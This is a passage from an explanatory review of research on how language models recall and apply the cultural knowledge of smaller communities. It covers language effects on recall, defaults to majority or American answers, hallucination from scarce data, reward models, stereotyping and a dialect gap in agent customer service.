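The researchers conclude that most of these models have not learned Igbo culture in any language, and that prompting in Igbo adds a separate problem of poor fluency. The English answers are strong evidence that the models lack this knowledge. Their knowledge scores do not change in Igbo, but this is much weaker evidence that language has no effect on them, because a model that scores around 0.1 out of 2 in English can hardly score lower.

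Scores had more room to fall on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, and for some models they fell a lot when the language changed. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 99.0% with everything in English to 46.1% with everything in Igbo, while Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped only from 99.2% to 98.1%. Gemini also gave by far the most knowledgeable answers of the eight models on the open questions, and its score for cultural accuracy rose from 0.24 in English to 0.78 in Igbo. These measurements are rough, with one rater, 59 questions and mostly older models, but Gemini's rise is too large to be explained by chance alone.

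### Reaching local knowledge through the local language

Gemini's improvement suggests that a model may recall some facts more readily in the language in which it learned them. There is evidence that knowledge does not transfer fully between languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gave a model further training on Persian text that never mentioned certain subjects, then tested in Persian whether the model could use what it had learned about them in English. The model scored 39.9%, compared with about 26% if nothing had transferred, so some of the English knowledge was available in Persian, but most was not.

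If models have trouble recalling in Persian what they learned in English, the reverse may also be true. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) looked for this reverse effect in 13 languages. It tested 79 models on two kinds of multiple-choice questions, general ones whose answers are the same everywhere and local ones about a particular country. Both kinds were asked in English and in the local language, and models that scored 35% or less on any set were left out.

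Raw scores on the two kinds of question are not comparable, because one set may simply be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability, θ, and the difficulty of the question, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Each language model gets a separate θ for each combination of question type and language. A question keeps the same b in both languages, so difficulty cancels out when they compare languages. They then calculate

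knowledge gap = (θ local questions, local language − θ local questions, English) − (θ general questions, local language − θ general questions, English).

The second bracket measures how much the model's performance drops outside English when no local knowledge is involved. Subtracting it from the first should leave the effect of language on access to local knowledge. The next table gives the averages, with languages grouped by how much text they have, from least to most. A negative number means English worked better.

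| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language cuts the odds of a correct answer to about 30% of their English level on general questions, but only to about 76% on local ones. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues infer that the local language usually gives better access to local knowledge, but that a model's poor command of the language hides this advantage. On average, a Nepali speaker would still have got slightly better answers about Nepal by asking in English. The leading commercial models, whose performance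 drops least outside English, did better on local questions in the local language for most of the 13 languages.

Translation could also explain the pattern. The general questions came from an English test that others had translated into the local languages, whereas the local questions were originally in the local language and Zhang and colleagues translated them into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it would lower the local-language scores on general questions and the English scores on local ones. Both effects would make the knowledge gap more positive, even for a model that recalls everything equally well in both languages. Native speakers checked the English translations of the local questions and removed the poor ones, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

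*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of exam questions, helps to separate the two explanations. It contains over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, all translated into English. On questions whose answers don't depend on the region, such as pure mathematics, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language than in English. The model is unlikely to be better at mathematics in dozens of other languages than in English, so translation probably made the questions harder, or some of the originals were in the model's training data.

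Gemini's advantage in the original language was 11.9 points on questions about topics documented mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures. For GPT-5.5 the two figures were 2.7 and 9.1 points, and for Claude Opus 4.7 they were 1.0 and 6.2. So all three models had an additional advantage of five to six points on local knowledge. Translation could explain some of this, because the name of a local dish or ritual is harder to translate than an equation, but it does not easily explain all of it.

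Weaker models showed the opposite result on the same local questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.5% right in the original languages and 35.4% in English, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. Its difficulty with the original languages evidently outweighed any better access to local facts that they provided.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement among the three studies comes from what the researchers chose to measure. On a quick reading, the Igbo study suggests that the language of a question hardly affects cultural knowledge, the 13-language study suggests that the local language helps, and the Cantonese and Bavarian study suggests that the models lack the knowledge.

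Most of the models barely knew the customs they had to explain in the Igbo questions, so changing the language could have little effect on how much knowledge they showed. Zhang and colleagues used exam-style multiple-choice questions and excluded the weakest models, so their sample consists of cases where a model knows at least something. Pei and colleagues didn't ask their questions in Cantonese or Bavarian, so they can't rule out that the models would have recalled a few more of the facts in those languages.

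These findings are compatible if the language of a question affects only how well a model retrieves knowledge it already has. A model that has little knowledge of a community will give poor answers in every language, and worse ones in the community's own language if it also handles that language badly. A leading model that handles the language well may give facts in that language that it would leave out in English. The share of the gap due to language therefore depends on the model, the language and how well documented the subject is. None of the three studies tested open-ended answers from the current leading models, which would be the closest match to what users now receive.

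Exam questions and facts from Wikipedia also differ from norms, which matter more for working out what a user wants. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which people from 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do everyday things in various situations, such as laughing at a funeral. With English prompts, the models were poor at telling which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

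Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in the languages of the original survey, for 16 societies and 30 situations. The correlations rose modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly clear comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced the difference between the two countries in English or Arabic. The models may never have learned that difference, or they may have information about it that neither language brought out.

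## Why does scarce data produce confident wrong assumptions?

A language model that has read little about a community often gives an answer that suits better-documented communities. Models rarely answer that they don't know, even when told to. In the riddle test, fewer than one answer in a hundred was "I don't know". Several stages of training seem to contribute to this behavior, though researchers have tested only some of them on cultural questions.

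### Recall depends on the number of documents

The more often a fact appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that supported the answers to trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when around ten documents supported the answer, and over 55% when around 10,000 did.

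People who answered with the background text available did best on the questions with the fewest supporting documents, so questions about rare facts are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that supported certain answers. Its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that having fewer documents lowers accuracy.

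A later test covered 38 newer models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked each model for ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each answer got a score from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the scores roughly followed a curve:

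score = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c).

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best fit had a = 1.48 and b = 0.46. On this curve, making a model ten times larger improves its score on a topic about as much as multiplying the number of published works on it by 1,600.

Larger models therefore do better on rare topics, but a gap can remain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Across all 24 topics, though, its scores were almost unrelated to the amount of literature on each topic, because most of its references were correct.

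Smith and colleagues couldn't see the training text, so they used published works as a stand-in. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used counts from the training text itself and found that accuracy rose with frequency in every model it tested that had public training data.

The best evidence on cultures specifically comes from *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had OLMo-7B, a small model with public training data, complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the training data and classed an item as memorised for a culture if the documents linked it to that culture much more strongly than to others.

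The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one item of clothing for only 45.

More text does not always help. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models working in Arabic had the most trouble with some of the most frequent Arab names and foods. Many of these words have several meanings, so they can appear often in text that has nothing to do with the name or the food.

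### Rare cases drift towards the common one

Weak recall explains why a model misses the local practice, but it doesn't explain why the model answers with the majority's practice instead. A standard method in statistics shows how that can happen. To estimate a rate for a small group, statisticians often mix the group's own data with the rate in the whole population:

estimate = (n × local rate + k × global rate) / (n + k).

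Here n is the number of examples from the group, and k is the number of examples that the global rate counts for. In the invented funeral example, 90% of local guests bring cash, while the model's general expectation is 20%. With k set at 100, the estimates are:

| Local examples | Estimated share of guests who bring cash |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |

With five local examples, the estimate barely moves from the global rate. "Cash" becomes the better guess only after 75 local examples. The formula is an illustration. Language models train by a different rule, which has no k.

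Mixing is sensible on average, because five examples are an unreliable guide and many small groups resemble the wider population. It works badly for communities that are both poorly documented and unusual. The estimate also doesn't show how little evidence it is based on. Five thousand examples from a place where 23% of guests bring cash would give the same 0.23. A statistician would give the estimate from five examples a wide margin of error and the estimate from five thousand a narrow one, but a model that only gives the likelier answer will output "food" in both cases.

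Actual models behave in a broadly similar way. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts made up 79% of the completions about food and 91% of those about clothing. Nearly all the generic clothing items appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training data as the memorised ones. The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures, such as the Japanese kimono to South Koreans. The less text there was about a culture's food, the more often completions for that culture contained another culture's dishes.

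These figures show that the model tends to use common items in place of distinctive ones, and that this is worse for cultures with less text. They don't measure how often the model was wrong. People in most countries do wear shirts, and biryani, which the study counts as an Indian dish that the model also assigned to Pakistanis, is popular in Pakistan. It is uncertain how far the result extends to much larger models trained to follow instructions.

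Weak models do something similar with scholarly references. When the smallest model tested by Smith and colleagues listed works on political science, eight of its nine references were to Robert Dahl's famous book *Polyarchy*, with different dates. Another small model named an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

Falling back on what is common can also produce correct answers during training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to appear more often in one model's training text. A model that always picks the country it has seen more often as the larger one will therefore often be right, even if it hasn't learned either country's area.

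### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can make up an answer when its training text gives no basis for telling a true statement from plausible false ones. The argument begins with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. If the model's probabilities are realistic, it must give some probability to the false statements, so it will sometimes produce them.

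Their main example is birthdays. Nothing about a person's name reveals the date, so a model can learn a birthday only by reading it. To estimate how many birthdays the training text has missed, they use an old result about sampling. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record, the chance that the next bird is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact statement is

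error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. The terms are:

- s, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer
- E, the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question
- N, the number of training examples
- δ, a measure of how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies.

The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. It holds even if the training text contains no errors and includes plenty of examples of "I don't know".

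Customs fit these conditions less well than birthdays do. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so 2/E is tiny, but a choice between cash and food has only one, so 2/E equals 2 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The third term grows as the set of facts shrinks, from about 0.12 for a million training examples to 0.90 for 10,000, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about a few hundred facts from one community taken alone.

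People who share a religion or a border often share practices, which makes customs somewhat predictable. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts, which a model must learn from observation, from systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. The date of a village feast is mostly arbitrary. What guests bring to a funeral is partly predictable, but the most obvious prediction may be the majority's custom.

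Kalai and colleagues also leave out errors that depend on something missing from the prompt. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. Wrongly guessing which community's funeral a user will attend is the same kind of error. The theorem is therefore more relevant to false statements about a community the user has named than to wrong assumptions about a user who hasn't named one.

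Experiments support the general idea. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Small neural language models trained on invented biographies showed the same tendency. Applying the argument to the customs of small cultures is still an extrapolation from birthdays, films and biographies.

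### Scoring that rewards a guess

A finished assistant can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and developers do train models to say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so models that guess have an advantage.

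In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also lost some right ones, so they scored lower on accuracy than they did without the remedy.

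They propose that test questions state the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. That should help when a model's probabilities reflect how little it knows. It would not help the funeral guest in the earlier illustration, because a model with only five local examples is falsely confident. It puts the probability of "food" at 77%, so it would still answer.

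The argument that scoring rewards guessing applies equally to questions on any subject, including small cultures. It is less clear how much of the models' tendency to guess instead of answering "I don't know" comes from scoring.

### Judges that don't know the culture

Later training can add errors. In one common method, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the reward model. If the raters or the reward model can't distinguish a correct account of a custom from a plausible wrong one, this training does little to favor the correct account.

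*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures, each with its own language. The reward model had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would score 25%. Other language models wrote the three wrong answers using reference material about the wrong culture, which makes the test a good check for customs attributed to the wrong culture. The best reward model averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% for Arabic to 83.4% for German. Reward models generally did worse in languages with less text, and questions about values were the hardest.

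The researchers then edited some of the answers. In one version they changed the cultural content but kept the name of the culture. In others they removed the name, changed the language or reworded the sentences. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the content changed, but weaker models' scores changed more in response to the superficial edits. An assistant trained with a weak reward model might therefore learn to mention the user's culture by name without getting its customs right.

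Reward models that judge culture poorly seem to produce weaker assistants. The researchers trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models, and those that scored higher on the cultural test produced models that did better on other cultural tests, including the everyday questions from *BLEnD*. Scores on a general multilingual test of reward models barely predicted these results, so the overall quality of the reward models is unlikely to be the only explanation. Training can reduce this weakness. Teaching a small reward model to write out cultural criteria before judging raised its score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions from 62.6% to 78.8%.

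None of the ten cultures in the study is a small community. The lower scores in languages with less text suggest that reward models would do even worse on Lumasaba speakers, but the study offers no direct evidence of this. It also didn't test human raters. A rater who has never heard of families recording funeral gifts might well mark down an answer that mentions the practice, and the reward model would then learn the same mistake.

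## Do models use what they know about a user's culture?

Scarce data can leave a model without a fact about a community, but a model can also fail to use a fact it has. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange", but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025), the source of the pumpkin example, measured this kind of gap in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most of the seven models tested did at least ten points better when they were asked in English and told where the user lived than when the language of the question was the only clue. Because the two prompts differ in language as well as in the clue, weak Bengali may explain part of the largest gap, which was 68 points for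 a small model called Aya. But the gaps became much smaller when the researchers put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, in front of the question. One word can't supply the answers, so the models must already have had many of them.

*The Culture Within* (2026) points out that a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or something else overrode it. A model that lacks the facts needs more text about the community, while a different prompt may be enough for one that has them.

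### Naming the country and choosing the unit

To tell these cases apart, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested separately whether models could work out a user's background and whether they acted on it, in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. Their dataset, CAPRI, has 4,992 English conversations with a chatbot. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows or how much a chair costs. Most of the questions concern temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, where the right unit depends on the user's country.

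The conversations give away the user's country to different degrees:

- The user asks the question with no conversation before it.
- A conversation comes first, with neutral wording wherever a cue could go.
- The conversation stops after one cue, such as a name, a shop or the format of a phone number.
- The conversation stops after a second cue.
- The whole conversation runs its course, with both cues in it.
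- The user says "I am from France", or wherever it is, in an otherwise neutral conversation.

In one task, the model had to name the user's country. In the other, it had to answer the user's question, and the researchers scored only the unit in its answer. In the second task's prompt, the researchers told the model to adapt its answer to the user's cultural background, but didn't tell it to work out that background first.

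Miao and colleagues describe the ideal answer with a formula that averages over the backgrounds a user might have:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ_B P(answer | conversation, B) × P(B | conversation).

B is a possible background, and Σ_B is the sum over all backgrounds. For each background, the model should weight the probability of an answer suited to a user with that background by the probability that this user has that background. Suppose the conversation makes it 80% likely that the user is French and 20% likely that the user is American. If people always want prices in their own currency, the weighted average is 80% for euros and 20% for dollars, so the model should answer in euros.

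The models did well on the part of the formula that concerns the user's background. Without cues, they almost never named the right country, since nothing in the conversation revealed it. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time without cues, because a model can often guess a plausible unit from the picture. But this accuracy improved much more slowly as cues were added, and with both cues it was still lower than their accuracy on country. Unlike in the earlier funeral example, where the model's prior caused the error, the cues in CAPRI corrected the models' estimate of where the user was from, but their answers often didn't match it.

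The conversations were clear enough for people to choose the right unit. People who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years played the chatbot's part and chose correctly 91% of the time. They were right only 75% of the time on American conversations mixed in as a check, so people also slip into the habits of the culture they have in mind.

The overall scores for units are a weak test of whether a model uses what it knows about the user's country. Eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout, so a model that always answered in metric units, and in dollars for prices, would score about 74%. Currency is a better test because every country in the set has its own. In a small follow-up, the researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese and gave them to one model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The language made the country easy to infer, but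 the model still quoted dollars 29% of the time when given only the question, and 5% of the time when given the whole conversation with both cues.

### Reasoning in steps

Much of the gap closed when the models reasoned before answering. Their ordinary reasoning mode helped, and instructions to infer the user's background first helped more. With those instructions, the best models chose the right unit at least as often as they named the right country. They can do better on units because a model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a Portuguese one will still answer in Celsius.

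This is good evidence that the larger models had both pieces of knowledge but weren't combining them, since the instructions contained no facts about any country. Smaller models improved less. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for phrases that explicitly linked the user's background to the choice of unit, and found them in 3% of cases for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 93% for the largest. The search missed links that were worded differently, so these figures are only rough estimates. Llama 3.2, which has no reasoning mode, kept a large gap even when users stated their country, and it may not have associated countries with their units.

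Leading assistants now reason before many of their answers, so they may make this mistake less often than CAPRI's results for direct answers suggest. The only closed commercial model in the study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed. The prompt also asked for an answer suited to the user's culture, which people rarely request in everyday chats.

### What models assume without cues

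When Miao and colleagues gave the models only the question, the most common answer was that the user's background was unknown. Models that named a country most often chose the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time. But the same models mostly preferred metric units, which Americans don't use in daily life. Prices were the exception, and Gemini quoted them in dollars every time.

The defaults for units therefore don't follow from the default country. Word counts only partly explain them. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the preference for dollars. But imperial units of speed were more common than metric ones in that text, and the models still tended to use metric.

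A much larger test of defaults found a stronger American influence. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages and never named a country. In the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses gave the American answer. The local answer is the same as the American one in 26% of cases, so coincidence explains only about half of the American answers.

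When models gave an American answer, they usually gave the right local one too, which is less serious than leaving it out. This happened in 17.5% of responses, as when a Korean speaker who asked for their phone code got South Korea's along with those of the United States and Japan. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, one model was asked in French when "the constitution" was signed and gave the date for the U.S. Constitution.

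Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that models favoured the larger countries within a language. Models gave answers for Spain and Mexico more often than an even spread would predict, and answers for Honduras and Bolivia less often. In French, they similarly favoured France over Haiti and Mali. Someone in Honduras can therefore get an answer meant for Mexico even when both the user and the model are fluent in Spanish. The test didn't cover any very low-resource language.

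### Requests that don't look like requests

Recognising that a remark is a request is harder than using the right currency, because people in different communities hint in different ways. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, showed eight models a picture of a social situation and a remark by someone in it. In one Korean item, someone says that a spot over there looks empty. The model had to choose among four readings, and the right one was a suggestion to park there. The next table gives the models' average accuracy at three levels of indirectness, with the researchers' examples.

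| Type of request | Example | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | "Can you open the window?" | 80% | 77% |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | 85% | 58% |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | 45% | 50% |

Almost all of the Korean disadvantage is in the middle row. Kim and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that the models often mistook Korean requests for plain statements. They attribute these errors to Korean food culture, group-minded norms, differences between generations, and words that imitate sounds or movements. Such cultural errors were rare in English.

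The size of the difference depends on the model. The two strongest models scored only slightly lower in Korean than in English, with Gemini 3 falling from 93% to 88% and GPT-5.2 from 82% to 78%. GPT-5.2's drop disappears if each level of indirectness counts equally, because the Korean set has a smaller share of easy items. Two small open models, Qwen3 and InternVL 3.5, lost 24 and 27 points, and about half of that remains after the same adjustment. The comparison is rough because there are only 57 Korean items and 45 English ones, and none are translations of each other.

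The study also can't show whether the models knew the relevant Korean norms but failed to apply them, as Kim and colleagues interpret the errors, or had never learned them. Research on Persian offers better evidence. Iranians practise *taarof*, a ritual politeness in which people make offers they don't mean literally and refuse things they want. For example, a taxi driver may offer a passenger a free ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. In *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), five models played one side of such exchanges. With English prompts that set the scene in Iran, the models responded appropriately in 34% to 42% of the cases that called for *taarof*. Native speakers did so in 81.8% of them, and people with no Iranian background in 42.3%.

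Translating the same scenes into Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 points and DeepSeek V3's from 36.6% to 68.6%. These models had evidently learned a good deal about *taarof* that they did not use when prompted in English. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models, whereas naming the country was enough in the case of the pumpkins. Models may be better at recalling a fact about a named country than at behaving as people there do, though all of these models are now old and the tests differ in other ways too.

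### Indirectness in smaller languages

Some similar work covers languages with less text, though little of it covers really small ones. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) has 578 test items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. When a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, she is inviting them to stay for a meal. None of the five models recognised the invitation. Some took it as an instruction about hygiene, and others as advice to eat at home. In Hindi, the models took "let's see, I'll try" to mean that the speaker would come to an event, while Hindi speakers hear a polite refusal.

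All five models are open, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial ones. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) found a large gap between open and commercial models in Slovene. It concludes that current models have become much better at nuance but can still miss what a speaker implies, especially when the expression is specific to the culture.

Models can misread indirect replies for reasons other than culture. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (Winkler, Blaschke and Plank, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, as when someone answers "Am I early?" with "A little." The small models trained for the study did poorly in all three languages, including English. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote and labelled training examples for them, labelled 65% correctly in English, 55% in Bavarian and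 45% in standard German, so it did better in the dialect than in the standard language. Two trained people agreed only moderately on the English replies. But the test replies came from film subtitles that the researchers translated into Bavarian, so the study doesn't test habits of speech peculiar to Bavaria.

### Communities that models barely know

CAPRI shows models failing to use knowledge that exists. Most of its ten countries are well documented, its main tests are in English, and facts such as Iran's currency are in any encyclopedia. Telling a model to reason in steps can only help it combine facts it already has. If it has never learned what Lumasaba speakers bring to a funeral, correctly inferring that a user speaks Lumasaba won't help it say what to bring.

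Models can also infer the wrong culture for users from smaller communities. A phone number or postcode identifies a country, but a Cherokee user's phone number looks like any other American one. A model that is good at inferring countries from such cues may become more confident that this user follows the majority's customs.

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of less documented cultures. It used 60 fictional users with Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali or Vietnamese backgrounds. Earlier chats revealed each user's customs, such as deferring to elders, without naming the culture. The models then answered a health question, and GPT-5.2 checked the answer against a list of ways to accommodate that user.

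GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, accommodated 3.5% of users' customs without access to earlier chats and 6.5% with it. Asking it to look for cultural cues step by step raised this to 10.3%, a far smaller gain than in CAPRI. Stating the customs outright raised it only to 22%, so a failure to infer them can't be the whole explanation. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring. A sensible answer about a rash needn't mention every custom on the list, and GPT-5.2, which also did the scoring, agreed with human checkers only 62% to 64% of the time.

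The step-by-step result is still a reason not to generalise from units of measurement. If a model has knowledge it isn't using, a change of prompt should bring out at least some of it, as it did with units and *taarof*. When no prompt does, it becomes more likely, though never certain, that the model lacks the knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about everyday norms, where the models they tested estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size.

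### The risk of stereotyping

Better use of cultural cues doesn't always help the user. Miao and colleagues chose to study units because they are relatively safe to adapt. They warn that adapting too much can perpetuate stereotypes, overlook people who belong to two cultures, and override what a user wanted. They also say that treating a country as a culture, as their own study does, may reinforce the idea that everyone in it is alike.

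When Veselovsky and colleagues told models where a user lived and asked for short stories, the stories became slightly more alike, and another model judged them more stereotyped. The researchers could avoid this by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, which made answers more local without naming a country and kept the stories as varied as before.

A model that changes its answer after a cue may also seem to be adapting to the user's culture when it isn't. CAPRI includes questions with no single right answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. A first cue changed one of Gemini's answers from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model was reacting to the presence of a cue and hardly to the country it indicated.

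Varadarajan and colleagues tested for stereotyping by having some of their fictional users reject their community's customs. GPT-5.2 did much better with the rejected customs, respecting the user's preference 51.7% of the time. But it scored 47.3% with no information about the user, so most of its apparent resistance to stereotypes came from leaving these customs out of its advice to everyone.

The averaging formula helps show when adaptation becomes stereotyping. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns an 80% probability to a patient coming from a country where 60% of people want relatives to share in medical decisions, and that 10% want this elsewhere. The average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50, so neither preference is a safe assumption. If the model instead picked the most likely country and then the most common preference there, it would treat the patient as certain to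 want relatives involved. Instructions to infer a user's background and then answer accordingly encourage this shortcut. The shortcut does little harm with currencies, because nearly everyone in France pays in euros, but people in the same country can differ a great deal in what they want from a doctor.

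## Do users from these communities get worse help?

Low scores on riddles and exam questions don't prove that anyone has received bad help, because much of what people ask an assistant has nothing to do with local customs, and users can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring help by paying people in four countries to complete tasks with an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions.

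Their participants were still doing set tasks in English rather than using an assistant for their own purposes in their own language. Studies that cover more communities tend to observe real users less directly. Some researchers reword real people's requests, some have a language model play the user, and some put a description of a user before a test question. Their results deserve progressively less weight, in roughly that order.

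### Customer service for real people

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customers' orders. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, choosing the most expensive if there are several. Participants read instructions like these, then chatted with the agent, GPT-4o, in their own words. A task counted as a success only if the shop's database ended up exactly as it should and the agent had given the customer all the required information.

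About 340 people took part, with four tasks each. In the United States, the researchers recruited White people who mostly speak Standard American English and Black people who mostly speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Models are trained on little text in this dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

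The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest group of African American dialect speakers, which had 22. Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34.

| Group | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 39.9 | 33.4 |
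| India | 46.2 | – | – |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5 | – | – |

Among the younger users, the best and worst results both come from the United States, and the other three countries fall in between. The differences between countries are not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that service was equal. Each country contributed only about 160 conversations, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

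The evidence for a dialect gap is much firmer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of the African American dialect. The odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for Standard American English speakers after adjusting for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 percentage points, but that figure is less precise because there were few older dialect speakers.

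The cause of the gap is less clear. The agent took the right kind of action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of tasks with speakers of the African American dialect and 25.2% of tasks with the other participants. Yet the two groups' messages were similar in length and politeness. All the dialect speakers were Black and all the others White, and the study relied on people's own descriptions of their everyday English. It therefore can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

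Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of them and the agent alone for 24.5%. Users sometimes misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. This can happen when people act out requests assigned to them, and it may be less common when they make requests of their own.

None of these tasks depended on local customs, and the instructions specified exactly what participants should want. The experiment therefore tests whether people get less help because of who they are or how they write, not how missing cultural knowledge affects that help. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, and newer agents may have a smaller dialect gap.

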